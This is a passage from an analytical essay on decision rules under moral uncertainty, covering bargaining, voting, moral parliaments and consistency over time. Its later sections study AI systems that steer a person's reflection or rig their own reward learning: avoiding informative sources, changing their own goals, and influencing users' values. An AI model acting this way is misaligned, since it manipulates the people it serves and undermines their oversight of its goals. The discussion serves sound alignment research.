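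His main argument against the independence axiom is about fairness. Alice and Bob, a married couple, are choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and they would choose Boston because Bob's preference is stronger. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which would suit him far better than either city, and they plan to move there if he gets it. Since Bob will probably do so well, they agree to choose Atlanta if he doesn't get the offer. When he doesn't get it, they keep to the agreement and don't want to pay to switch to Boston. The chance of California has reversed their ranking of the other two cities, which violates the axiom.

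The valley can work the same way. Suppose there was an 80% chance that the government would build the large hospital whatever the woman did. With the worst outcomes as the fallback, she wanted q to have an 80% chance overall, but the most she could give it was 20%, so her best plan was to choose q for certain if the government decided against the hospital. If the government does decide against it, she should choose q without a lottery, although she would have held one if the government had never been involved.

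This reasoning is persuasive for Alice and Bob, who both exist and agreed to the plan when Bob's prospects were good, but less so for the woman, because people in the valley need medical care now and it is hard to see why a hospital that nobody built should count against building one. A defender of the axiom could also say that Bob's earlier chance is part of the outcome, so "Atlanta after Bob had his chance" differs from "Atlanta". That would make the couple's choices consistent with the axiom, but if we can always redescribe outcomes like this, the axiom rules out very little.

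Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have a different doubt about lotteries. They describe James, who is unsure whether to give his money to reduce poverty or to help animals, and feels drawn to splitting it. The Nash product can support a split even if each extra dollar does as much good as the last. But it depends only on each theory's *expected* utility, so it ranks giving everything to one cause, chosen with a suitably weighted coin, as equal to the split. Most people who want to split their donations would probably disagree, because they want to do some good on each view, and the coin guarantees that they will do none on one of them.

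### Deciding one thing at a time

Every choice that maximizes the Nash product also maximizes some weighted sum of utilities, but the weights can change from one decision to the next. Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, give an example with two equally likely moral theories and a fallback of 0. In the first decision, option A is worth 1 to the first theory and 0 to the second, and option B is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second. The second decision is the same, except that A is worth 2 to the first theory. Maximizing the Nash product gives an even lottery between A and B in both decisions. In the first decision, that lottery maximizes a weighted sum only if the theories have equal weights, and in the second, only if the second theory has twice the weight of the first. Hänni and Popper conclude that Nash bargaining isn't a rational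 method for more than one decision.

Someone who rejects expected utility theory might not mind that the weights change, but the example also shows a more practical problem. If we add the utilities from the two decisions, the lotteries are worth 1.5 according to the first theory and 1 according to the second. The person could instead follow the second theory in the first decision and the first theory in the second. That would be worth 2 according to the first theory and still 1 according to the second, so deciding separately misses a chance to trade. Averaging with a fixed exchange rate avoids this problem if the decisions don't affect each other.

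Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the *problem of small worlds*. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is equally torn between total utilitarianism, under which the choice of donation matters much more, and common-sense morality, under which not killing matters much more. If Jenny treats these as two decisions, maximizing the Nash product means tossing a coin for each. If she treats them as one, it can mean letting the two die and funding work to reduce extinction risk, so that she follows each theory on the choice that matters more under that theory.

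Combining every decision in a lifetime would solve the problem in principle, but nobody can do that. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that a person's options are the plans they can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both matters together, so she should. This is sensible in her case, but it makes the right choice depend on how far ahead a person can plan. If the woman can think only about the valley today, she may toss a coin over it, while a better planner with the same selves would give self A the valley in return for concessions elsewhere.

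### Small probabilities

Changing the units of one self's values doesn't change which option has the highest Nash product, so a very unlikely self can't control the woman's decision merely by having an enormous exchange rate. Kaczmarek and colleagues count this as a major advantage, and they show that multiplying one theory's values by ten leaves the chosen option unchanged.

However, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that the rule isn't completely immune to fanaticism. An unlikely theory can also determine the choice if failing to agree would be disastrous according to the likely theory but only slightly bad according to the unlikely one. Suppose self A's probability is just 0.01, and without an agreement every clinic in the region would close, which self B rates at −100 and self A at 0. The rule then chooses q for certain. At that point, moving one percentage point of probability from q to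 r would reduce self A's gain by 1% but increase self B's by only about 0.005%. Even after we weight these changes by 0.01 and 0.99, self A's loss is about twice self B's gain. Although self B is 99 times as likely as self A, she has almost no bargaining power because she has so much to lose if they don't agree.

The woman can prevent this by choosing the fallback only from undominated options, which rules out closing every clinic because both selves prefer q. In this two-option case, q's chance then falls to 1%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find it unclear whether the conditions for fanaticism arise in realistic cases, and they aren't sure that fanaticism is always a mistake. In 2019 they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of averaging, but by the published version of 2024, as Kaczmarek and colleagues report, they considered it neither obviously superior nor clearly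 inferior.

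## Favourites, votes and parliaments

With bargaining, the woman doesn't need an exchange rate between her selves, but she has to choose a fallback for each self in case they fail to agree, and that choice can determine the result. If she thinks nobody can compare her selves or say what the fallback would be, she could try a simpler rule.

### Following the likeliest self

She could do whatever the most probable self wants, which means following self B and choosing r. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty call this rule My Favourite Theory. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, notes that many people already act this way. They call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to live by that theory.

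*In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) supports the rule partly by criticising its rivals. Averaging needs an exchange rate, and Gustafsson and Torpman doubt that anyone can find one that isn't arbitrary. Other rivals need no exchange rate but can lead to circular choices. Suppose someone always picks whichever of two options is more likely to be better. With the three selves who rank a wilderness, a hospital and a farm in rotated orders, this person would swap a farm for a hospital, the hospital for a wilderness and the wilderness for a farm, and might pay a small fee each time. Following a single self avoids this, as long as that self's preferences are consistent.

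Critics complain that the rule ignores how much is at stake. If k were 100, the woman would build self B's hospital even though self A would lose enormously. But saying that self A has more at stake means comparing the two selves, so the complaint has no force against someone who thinks such comparisons are meaningless. How good the rule is therefore depends on how strong the case against such comparisons is.

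A harder problem is that the favourite depends on how finely we divide the selves. If we divide self B into two similar selves, self A becomes the favourite and the woman's choice switches from r to q, although both new selves still want the hospital. To settle such cases, Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two moral theories as one if and only if the person is certain never to face a choice on which the theories would conflict.

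MacAskill and colleagues reply that this test leaves almost every theory with a tiny credence. In their example, Tracy has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism. She doesn't know how much extra weight the badly off should get, so she gives 1% to each of 98 versions of prioritarianism. These versions all agree about the choice in front of her, but they might disagree in some rare future case, so the test counts them as separate theories and Tracy has to follow utilitarianism. The test would work even worse for reflected selves. Hardly any two runs of the woman's reflection would end in exactly the same values, so if only two of 100 runs matched, she would have to follow those two.

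Gustafsson thinks the Tracy example fails. One defense of it is that Tracy should do what is most likely to be right, but that leads back to the circle. The other is that the 98 versions are really a single view, but then there is a proper way to count theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. He adds that a theory with an arbitrary number in it may deserve a handicap. His reply is clever, but it doesn't help the woman much, because she has no neutral way to group her runs, and valuing a clinic at exactly 0.5 is not a defect in self B.

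Gustafsson has since given up the rule for a different reason. Over a series of choices, it can lead to a plan that is worse, according to every theory, than another available plan. He raises the same objection to the Borda count and to scaling by variance.

The woman could instead choose the option that is most likely to be best. Splitting a self then makes no difference, because similar selves still support the same option. But this rule can't select a compromise that is nobody's first choice. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who thinks chimpanzee welfare is equally likely to matter a great deal or not at all. Two of her options are each right on one view and extremely wrong on the other. The third is slightly wrong on both. Most people would choose the third, but Susan knows it isn't the best option, so neither of these rules would let her choose it.

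### Voting with probabilities as weights

A vote can take second choices into account. In another of MacAskill and colleagues' examples, a judge called Julia is confident that a defendant is innocent, but knows that a crowd will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She can convict him, call for a retrial or acquit him, and she has credence in three theories:

- a form of utilitarianism (35%), which ranks conviction first, then the retrial, then acquittal
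- common-sense morality (34%), which ranks the retrial first, then acquittal, then conviction
- a theory based on duties (31%), which ranks acquittal first, then the retrial, then conviction

Conviction is best according to the most likely theory, but the retrial comes first or second on all three. MacAskill and colleagues favor the Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option ranked below it by a theory and weights those points by the credence in that theory. The retrial scores 0.35 × 1 + 0.34 × 2 + 0.31 × 1 = 1.34, against 0.96 for acquittal and 0.70 for conviction.

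Specialists in voting usually prefer methods that elect any option that beats every other one in direct comparisons. These methods would also choose the retrial. MacAskill and colleagues reject them because becoming more confident in a moral view can lead to a result that is worse by that view's standards. One such method picks the option whose biggest defeat is smallest. In an example with four options and five moral views, raising the credence in one view from 1/16 to 1/4 changes this method's winner from that view's second choice to its third, while the Borda winner changes from that view's last choice to its second.

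Among rules that award points by rank, only the Borda count ranks all options equally whenever the two options in every pair are equally likely to be the better one. Whether they should tie is debatable. If someone is evenly split between the ranking x, y, z and its reverse, all three options tie, although a cautious person might prefer y because it is never the worst. MacAskill and colleagues answer that the Borda count is neutral about risk, just as plain averaging is.

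The table shows the scores for the valley, with half a point for each tie.

| Option | Self A's points | Self B's points | Weighted score | Weighted score without s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| q | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| r | 0.5 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| s | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 | – |

Option r wins narrowly, but q and r tie if the woman crosses out s. Listing an option twice can also change the result. If she lists p both with and without a signpost that neither self cares about, q wins by 2.7 to 2.6. As with scaling by variance, the remedy is to make the two versions of p share the weight of one option, and r then wins again.

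Tarsney objects that the Borda count implicitly turns rankings into quantities. In the valley example, self A's points fall by 2 between the best and worst options, and self B's fall by 3, so the woman is using an exchange rate of about 0.67 that she never chose. Crossing out s raises it to 0.75. The points also put the clinic exactly halfway between nothing and the hospital for self B. This matches how self B values the clinic, but the points would be the same if she valued it at 0.01 or 0.99.

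Tarsney also doubts that any natural way of weighting the options would keep irrelevant features of the situation from affecting the result. He prefers the *uncovered set*. Roughly, this method discards an option if some other option beats it directly and does at least as well against everything else. In the valley this leaves only r, because self B has more than half of the probability. With the wilderness, the hospital and the farm it leaves all three. That seems fair given how little information three rankings contain, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose among them.

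MacAskill and colleagues wouldn't use the Borda count in the valley either, because the woman's selves have utilities and the count ignores them. They reserve it for theories that only rank options. Kant, for example, held that murder is worse than lying and that lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it may make no sense to ask whether the first gap is larger than the second. If theories have utilities that can't be compared between theories, MacAskill and colleagues would equalize the variances of those utilities.

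A person could also have some selves with utilities and others with only rankings. Combining the comparable selves first and adding the rankings afterward can go wrong. Suppose a self with a probability of 4/9 ranks x first, y second and z third. Two other selves have comparable utilities. One, with a probability of 2/9, values x, y and z at 20, 10 and 0, and the other, with a probability of 3/9, values them at 0, 10 and 20. If we combine these two first, z comes out best, and their joint weight of 5/9 is enough for it to win. If we then learn that the self with 2/9 was impossible, the first self's share rises to 4/7 and x wins, even though x was the option the excluded self liked best. MacAskill and colleagues therefore tentatively prefer to combine all the selves in one step, treating Borda points as if they were utilities and scaling them by variance along with the actual utilities.

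### A parliament of selves

In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests a procedure that leaves more room for compromise. Each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Someone with 90% confidence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might live selfishly but give part of their income to research on threats to humanity's survival. The utilitarian delegates would give up their influence on almost everything else to get this. Bostrom offers the model as a metaphor that seems roughly right, and admits that it leaves much open.

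Under ordinary majority voting, 51 delegates out of 100 could ignore the other 49. To prevent this, Bostrom has the delegates believe that a lottery will settle each vote, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This gives them a reason to bargain even with a small group. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, which keeps the person from acting on a view with very little support.

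*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops this version in more detail. In its example, Kira is choosing dinner and has credence in four moral views. The table shows which dishes each view permits.

| Dish | Only humans matter (40%) | Vertebrates matter too (30%) | All animals matter (10%) | Never eat pork (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | yes | no | no | no |
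| Linguine with clams | no | yes | no | yes |
| Lentil curry | no | no | yes | yes |

If Kira follows her favourite theory, she orders the pork pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think a parliament would probably settle on the curry, which no delegate strongly opposes. They also point out that dividing a theory in two doesn't change the outcome, because its delegates keep their votes. And a theory can't gain delegates by treating every decision as a catastrophe, which limits fanaticism.

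Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament finds compromises that averaging misses. Suppose one option is worth 10 on the first theory and 1 on the second, another is worth 1 and 10, and a compromise is worth 5 on both. However we weight the theories, one of the first two options averages at least 5.5, so averaging never picks the compromise. But it is hard to see why their parliament would pick it either. With equal numbers of delegates, each side expects 5.5 from the lottery, so neither has a reason to accept 5 unless it dislikes risk, though both would accept a compromise worth 6.

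The valley example works much as it did when each self held a lottery ticket. If self A's 40 delegates vote for q, there is no deal to make and r wins. The delegates thought they had a 40% chance of getting q, but they had none. The pretended lottery therefore protects a minority only when both sides can gain from a deal, as they can if A's delegates would vote for p instead. In that case, q wins if the deal gives it a chance of more than 50%.

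The trick can also backfire. Suppose three selves with a probability of 24% each want a hospital, and each slightly prefers a different site. A fourth self, with a probability of 28%, wants a ski resort that the other three would hate. The delegates who want a hospital see no need to agree on a site, because they believe the chance of a hospital somewhere is 72% either way. But the ski resort gets the most votes, so the woman has to build it. She could prevent this by treating the three sites as one option, but then she has to decide which options belong together.

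Newberry and Ord concede that votes on separate decisions can form a cycle, and that real parliaments differ in almost every respect, so there is no accepted model to copy. Specifying the moral parliament fully may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

Some supporters of Yudkowsky's proposal for AI have applied the parliament to a single person. They would simulate many versions of the person, starting from different ages and following different paths, and seat some of them as delegates who vote and trade. This answers Sobel's objection about too many voices by giving them a way to reach a decision. The supporters offer the parliament as a reasonably accurate way for an AI to find out what is good for the person, not as a definition of it.

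One objection is that nobody thinks a parliament solves the problem of comparing well-being between people, so it is unclear why it should solve that problem within one person. The objection seems right about comparison. A vote among citizens settles what they will do without showing who had the most to lose, and they may accept it because they have to live together and each had a say. If both selves are legitimate results of reflection, the woman might reasonably want to settle the matter that way, but she won't learn from the vote which of her values matters more.

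Someone also has to decide who gets a seat. If most of the lives a person could lead would drive them insane, choosing delegates at random would fill most of the parliament with insane delegates. Even sane delegates have each lived only one life and may misjudge the others. The problem of counting paths also applies here. Listing the woman's ten summers separately cut self B's share of the paths from 0.6 to 0.21. In a parliament, this would reduce self B from 60 seats to 21 and give self A a large majority. Finally, if the simulations are detailed enough, the delegates might themselves be people, and whoever runs the parliament would have duties to them.

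### Trolleys on a grid

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, implemented and tested two voting rules. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest total score. They scored the program separately under two moral theories and set its credence in each. The utilitarian score counted all harm to people, while the deontological score, based on a rule against causing harm, counted only harm that the program caused.

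The program moved around small grids modeled on the runaway trolley cases. If it did nothing, the trolley hit X people. The program could stand on a switch to send the trolley down another track, where it would hit one person. In some versions, the program could also push a large man into the trolley's path.

The first rule, *Nash voting*, works like a parliament in which a learning agent represents each theory. All the agents start with the same number of votes, and at every step they spend votes for or against each action. The program weights the votes by credence and takes the action with the highest total. Each agent learns to spend its votes in the way that most improves its own theory's score. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy, and not to the Nash product.

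The second rule, *variance voting*, leaves no room for tactics. For each theory *i*, the program estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the total score to expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then carries on with its compromise policy. It takes the action with the highest value of

Σ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the credence in the theory, and μᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ over the available actions. The variance σᵢ² measures how much Qᵢ differs between actions, averaged over all the situations the program meets. Earlier work on scaling by variance considered single choices, so it didn't settle which variance to use when one decision leads to another.

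With a single trolley, Nash voting always followed the theory with more credence, however many people were on the track, because each agent spent its whole budget on its favourite action whether it had a lot to gain or a little. When the program faced two trolleys in a row and couldn't predict how many people the second would threaten, the agents learned to save votes if the first decision was minor, so the number of people began to affect the result.

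Variance voting responded to the number of people even with one trolley, because it uses the same scale for small accidents and large ones. For example, suppose X, the number of people in the trolley's path, is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10. Under the formula, the program diverts the trolley from ten people if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 0.37, but from two people only if its credence is above about 0.84.

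A second experiment offered a compromise, with these scores:

| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley toward two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Variance voting diverted the trolley when the two credences were fairly close, and did so more often as X rose. Nash voting almost never did, and instead pushed the man or did nothing, depending on which theory had more influence. Ecoffet and Lehman suspected that each agent had learned to counter its opponent too well. When they retrained the agents against opponents whose theory varied at random, Nash voting sometimes chose the compromise of diverting the trolley.

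Variance voting failed the third test. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, with a utilitarian score of −300 and a deontological score of −10. Neither theory would favor it, but adding it made the program do nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. The new action widened the utilitarian spread far more than the deontological one, so the utilitarian preference for saving people on the track counted for less. In the example where X is between 1 and 10, the credence needed to save ten people would rise from 0.37 to about 0.78. Adding doomsday had no such effect on Nash voting. Ecoffet and Lehman note that the program could delete an action this bad, but they see no obvious way to extend this remedy to subtler cases.

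Training with Nash voting was also often unstable, and in some cases there may be no stable equilibrium. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest, but didn't test, that one agent could learn to create emergencies for another agent so that it uses up its budget. They don't recommend either rule for every purpose. The experiments show that these failures occur in working programs as well as on paper, but they used only two theories with hand-written scores on a small grid, so we can't infer how common the failures would be in realistic decisions.

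Later proposals include the trimmed mean of Szabo and colleagues, which needs a common scale, and the property theory of Kaczmarek and colleagues, which doesn't. Ecoffet and Lehman also suggested assuming that a common scale is hard to find rather than impossible. Researchers could then ask people what a program should do in many different situations and work out the scale from their answers.

### What each rule leaves out

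| Rule | Information it ignores | Choice in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the likeliest self | What all the other selves want | r |
| Choose the option most likely to be best | How each self ranks the options below her favorite | r |
| Borda count | How large the gaps are between one option and the next | r |
| Parliament | How one self's stakes compare with another's | r, or possibly q |

Following the most likely self is reasonable when one self has nearly all the probability, or when a decision is too minor to deserve more thought. It is much harder to justify when the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The Borda count suits selves who can rank the options but can't say how far apart they are, provided the woman settles the list of options before she counts. A parliament is most useful when she must make several decisions together, because self A's delegates can then give way on matters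 they hardly care about in return for getting their way on the valley.

None of the four rules compares stakes between selves. Suppose losing the wild valley would devastate self A, while losing the hospital would only mildly disappoint self B. The woman would make the same choice if A were the one mildly disappointed and B the one devastated. She should be comfortable with that only if she is convinced that comparing their stakes is meaningless, not just difficult.

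## Acting on the result over time

Most of the examples so far involve a single choice. But the woman will keep reflecting after she decides about the valley, and her probabilities will change. A rule that looks sensible for each choice can then lead her to make a series of choices that every self expects to be worse than another series. Her choices may also affect which self she becomes, so a choice could raise the average by changing her instead of the valley.

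### A series that every self expects to be worse

Gustafsson and Torpman thought that following the most likely theory led to consistent choices over time, but Gustafsson abandoned the rule after finding a case like the one below.

Suppose selves A and B are equally likely at first. A preliminary round of simulated reflection will soon raise the probability of one of them to 0.6, but the woman does not know which. She must then choose between a compromise and a bold plan that suits the more likely self. Each self's utilities are on its own scale.

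| | If the result favors self A | If the result favors self B |
|---|---|---|
| Bold plan | 5 for A, 1 for B | 1 for A, 5 for B |
| Compromise | 4 for A, 4 for B | 4 for A, 4 for B |

1. If the result favors self A, the likelier self prefers the bold plan, by 5 to 4. The same is true of self B if the result favors her. So a woman who follows the likelier self always takes the bold plan.
2. The result is evidence about which self is right. By Bayes' rule, if self A is right, the chance of a result that favors her is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.6.
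3. If self A is right, always taking the bold plan is therefore worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on her scale. By symmetry, it is worth 3.4 on self B's scale if self B is right.
4. Always taking the compromise is worth 4 to each.

The woman could have expected to do better by making the opposite choice each time, whichever self turns out to be right. In general, if the result shifts the probabilities by ε, the bold series is worth 3 + 4ε to each self, which is less than 4 whenever ε is below 1/4. This argument doesn't involve comparing one self's units with the other's.

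The Borda count and scaling by range or variance fail in the same way if the woman applies them to the options in front of her. With only two options, each of these rules picks the one the likelier self prefers. Scaling by range, for example, sets k at 3 if the result favors self A and at 1/3 if it favors self B.

No fixed exchange rate would lead her to take the bold plan both times. If the result favors self A, averaging selects the bold plan only if 0.6k is more than 0.4 × 3, so k must be above 2. If the result favors self B, 0.6 must be more than 0.4k × 3, so k must be below 0.5.

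*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves a theorem that helps explain this. It considers a machine that acts for several people with different beliefs. For example, Alice is 90% sure that a cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Half the cake is worth 20 to either of them, and the whole cake is worth 30. If the whole cake goes to whoever is right about the color, each expects to get 27 (90% of 30), so both prefer this to splitting it. To avoid any policy that everyone expects to be worse than some alternative, the machine has to start with fixed weights on the people's utilities and then multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the machine observes.

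The woman's selves can be treated as these people. A result that favors self A has a probability of 0.6 if A is right and 0.4 if B is right. Multiplying the weights by these numbers is equivalent to updating the selves' probabilities by Bayes' rule and leaving k unchanged. So she should change her probabilities in response to evidence but keep her exchange rate the same when she gets a new list of options.

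The stakes depend on the news, which may seem odd, so Gustafsson gives a second version in which a separate random event determines which self the bold plan suits. The plan is now worth 7 to that self and 1 to the other, and the compromise is worth 6 to both. Under the same rules, the person takes the bold plan only when it suits the likelier self. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, this series of choices is worth 5.3 to each self, while always compromising is worth 6.

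The woman could avoid the problem by choosing a whole plan at the start and sticking to it. When she chose, neither self would want the bold plan both times, and scaling by range over all the plans would select the compromise. But following the plan later because of how it looked at the start would mean ignoring what she had since learned, or letting options she could no longer take affect her choice. Gustafsson finds both implausible. He concludes that averaging at a constant exchange rate might still be the best approach, even if the rate is arbitrary. His argument is a good reason to fix a rate, but it doesn't help her decide between 0.6 and 0.8.

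### Cycles

Narrow normalization, which rescales utilities separately for each decision, can also make the woman's choices cycle. The appendix to *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves this with three theories. We can use the three selves who ranked a wilderness, a hospital and a farm in rotated orders, and suppose each values her first choice at 2, her second at 1 and her third at 0.

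| | Self 1 (probability 0.4) | Self 2 (0.3) | Self 3 (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilderness | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Hospital | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Farm | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If the woman has to choose between the farm and the hospital, any narrow rule gives each self's preferred option a 1 and the other a 0. The hospital wins by 0.7 to 0.3, because selves 1 and 2 prefer it. In the same kind of two-way choice, the wilderness beats the hospital by 0.7 to 0.3, and the farm beats the wilderness by 0.6 to 0.4. Someone who started with the farm could make all three swaps and end up with the farm again.

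The rescaling loses the fact that self 1 prefers the wilderness to the farm twice as strongly as it prefers the hospital to the farm. If the woman keeps the numbers in the table for every choice, the averages are 1.1 for the wilderness, 1.0 for the hospital and 0.9 for the farm, and there is no cycle.

### Probabilities that vary with the option

A fixed exchange rate isn't enough if the probabilities depend on which option the woman is evaluating. Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue in *Accounting for Context* that an agent should trust a moral theory less where it is hard to apply. They show that this can lead an agent to choose one option over another that every theory ranks higher.

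One example is a firefighting robot in a burning hospital during a blockade. Scarce insulin is in the left room and an unconscious patient is in the right. One theory requires calculating the consequences of every action. A second provides a rule about saving lives for some cases and requires calculation only where no rule applies. The robot has too little computing power to calculate reliably, so it multiplies a theory's credence by 0.1 wherever the theory relies on calculation, then rescales the credences to sum to 1.

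| | Credence for left room | Value of left room | Credence for right room | Value of right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always calculate | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Follow rules first | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted average | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories favor the left room, but the robot goes right, which violates the Pareto condition. Szabo and Modgil prove that weighted averaging can always violate this condition if the context can change the credences freely.

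They don't consider it a fault. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when we combine the groups. At the University of California, Berkeley, departments admitted women at higher rates than men, but men had a higher admission rate overall because more women applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

The comparison seems weak, because an admission rate has a meaningful zero and a theory's values may not. If we add 3 to both of the first theory's values, its ranking of the rooms stays the same, but the averages become 4 for the left room and 3 for the right, so the robot goes left. If the robot can't reliably calculate the consequences of saving the insulin, revising its estimate of those consequences would make more sense than changing its credence in the theory. The woman should use the same probabilities for every option she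 compares, unless the options affect what she would conclude on reflection.

### Steering the reflection

With k = 1, option q scores 0.7. Suppose the woman's helper wants to raise this score and can arrange for her to spend ten summers in the backcountry before she nurses anyone. If the helper does this, she is certain to become self A and q scores 1.0, even though the valley has the same wilderness and the same modest clinic as before.

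The helper could get the same score by turning her into self B and building the hospital. It would be even easier to turn her into the serene self, who is almost perfectly content whatever happens. If the common scale puts that self's contentment near 1, the helper could score nearly 1.0 without doing anything for the valley.

Conversations can influence reflection unintentionally. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that people who used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as a thinking partner temporarily shifted their priorities toward more personal concerns. The conversations weren't meant to persuade and didn't name any values, but the shift was about as large as those in experiments designed to change values. The study can't separate the effect of the conversation from that of the extra time and thought it prompted. Since the shift faded, it isn't evidence that a chatbot can change the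 outcome of a long reflection. But a helper who recorded the woman's values straight after such a conversation could easily mistake a temporary shift for the values she would reach on reflection.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when a machine has to learn its goal while already pursuing it. The paper compares the machine to a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the first answer. The child would score 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor, because banking is easier to do well in. If the child knows that their mother will say "banker" and their father "doctor", they can choose their own goal by choosing whom to ask.

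Now suppose asking the mother lowers the score by 1 point, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1, even though asking the father would have been better for either career taken alone. The valley example works the same way. If steering the woman toward self A lowers the score by 0.1 on both selves' scales, the helper gets 0.9 instead of 0.7 by steering her and choosing q. But both selves would rather have q without that loss.

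Armstrong and colleagues also trained programs on a small grid with two parents, some money and a stethoscope. Each step reduced the score by 0.1. When both parents were going to say "doctor", the program learned to avoid them. It remained formally undecided and went to the money, which it scored at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. By the doctor's standard, this scored −0.1, while going to the stethoscope would have scored 0.9. A helper with the wrong incentives might similarly stop the woman from reflecting if her likely conclusion would be hard to satisfy.

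They define two properties that a learning process should have:

- It is *unriggable* if nothing the agent does can change, on average, the goal it expects to learn.
- It is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts outside the agent's control, so that the agent can discover it but not alter it.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program will play white or black at chess, and the program's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the program can change its goal to a win for the other side. The chance that its goal will be a win for white is one half whether or not it does this, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program reverses its goal.

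### Fixing the distribution in advance

The simplest remedy is to write down the probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 before anyone acts, and to score every plan with them. Steering the woman toward self A and choosing q then scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, the same as choosing q without steering. If steering itself lowers the score by 0.1, the plan scores 0.6, so the helper has a reason not to steer her.

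But frozen numbers also prevent the helper from responding to real discoveries about where her reflection leads. Armstrong and colleagues suggest fixing the question instead of the answer. They imagine telling a machine to pursue the goal written in an envelope. If somebody wrote the goal an hour ago, the machine can't influence it. If somebody will write it in an hour, the machine can write its own. If the goal is instead whatever somebody *would have* written had nobody switched the machine on, the machine can look for evidence about the goal but can't change it. The woman's helper could similarly aim to satisfy the self she would have become without the helper.

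This needs a clear account, correct from the start, of what would have happened otherwise. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. The woman therefore has to choose between protecting her reflection from interference and being able to correct the procedure if it was badly specified.

Even an assistant that always serves a person's original values can have reason to change the person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original values would push him into poetry and keep him there, although this would make him want to leave. Serving a person's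 original values can also lock in bad ones. If the person were a committed conspiracy theorist, the assistant would keep showing him conspiracy theories and would try to win him back if he lost interest.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI system whose users' values can change. They find that each one either gives the system a reason to influence people badly or makes it too cautious to be useful. For example, a system that aims for the values a person would have had without it gives up on helping them develop better ones. One of their own proposals allows only policies that every possible version of the person considers at least as good as the system doing nothing. If doing nothing leaves the valley at p, this rule permits q but forbids r. Where people's possible values conflict more, it may permit only doing nothing.

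A ban on all influence would also exclude a lot that people value. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that schools deliberately teach fairness and tolerance, and that public health campaigns try to change people's taste for smoking. Such cases are difficult to separate from manipulation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with chatbots, counts a change of values as genuine learning if the person thinks the new view over and feels it represents them. This is a reasonable way to classify conversations, but it is too weak to protect a reflection procedure. If the helper turned the woman into self A by planning her summers, she would probably think the result over carefully and feel it was her own.

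### The value of waiting

The woman can also raise her score honestly, by finding out which self is right before she decides. With k = 1, she would choose q if self A were right and r if self B were right, and either choice would be worth 1. The best she can do now is 0.7, so the information is worth 0.3. If a delay reduces the value of every result by the same proportion, she should wait if more than 70% of the value would remain.

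The steering helper also got from 0.7 to 1.0, so you can't tell learning from steering by the score alone. The difference is in how the probabilities change. Suppose a test identifies the right self nine times out of ten. It points to self A with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, and the woman's probability that A is the right self then rises to 0.857. Otherwise her probability falls to 0.069. The average is 0.42 × 0.857 + 0.58 × 0.069 ≈ 0.4, which is where it started. If the helper's plan predictably raises self A's probability, she isn't just learning which self is right.

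This test would raise her score to 0.93, so it would be worth waiting for if the delay preserved more than about 75% of the value. For a perfect test, the required share depends on the exchange rate. It is lowest, at about 67%, when k is 0.75 and the two options are tied. It rises to 83% when k is 3, because q is then already a fairly safe choice.

A real delay wouldn't affect both selves equally. Suppose the decision covers the next 20 years, every year counts the same, and the valley stays at p while the woman reflects. Self A loses nothing, because the valley is wild throughout, but self B goes without any health care. If reflection takes *d* years, waiting is worth

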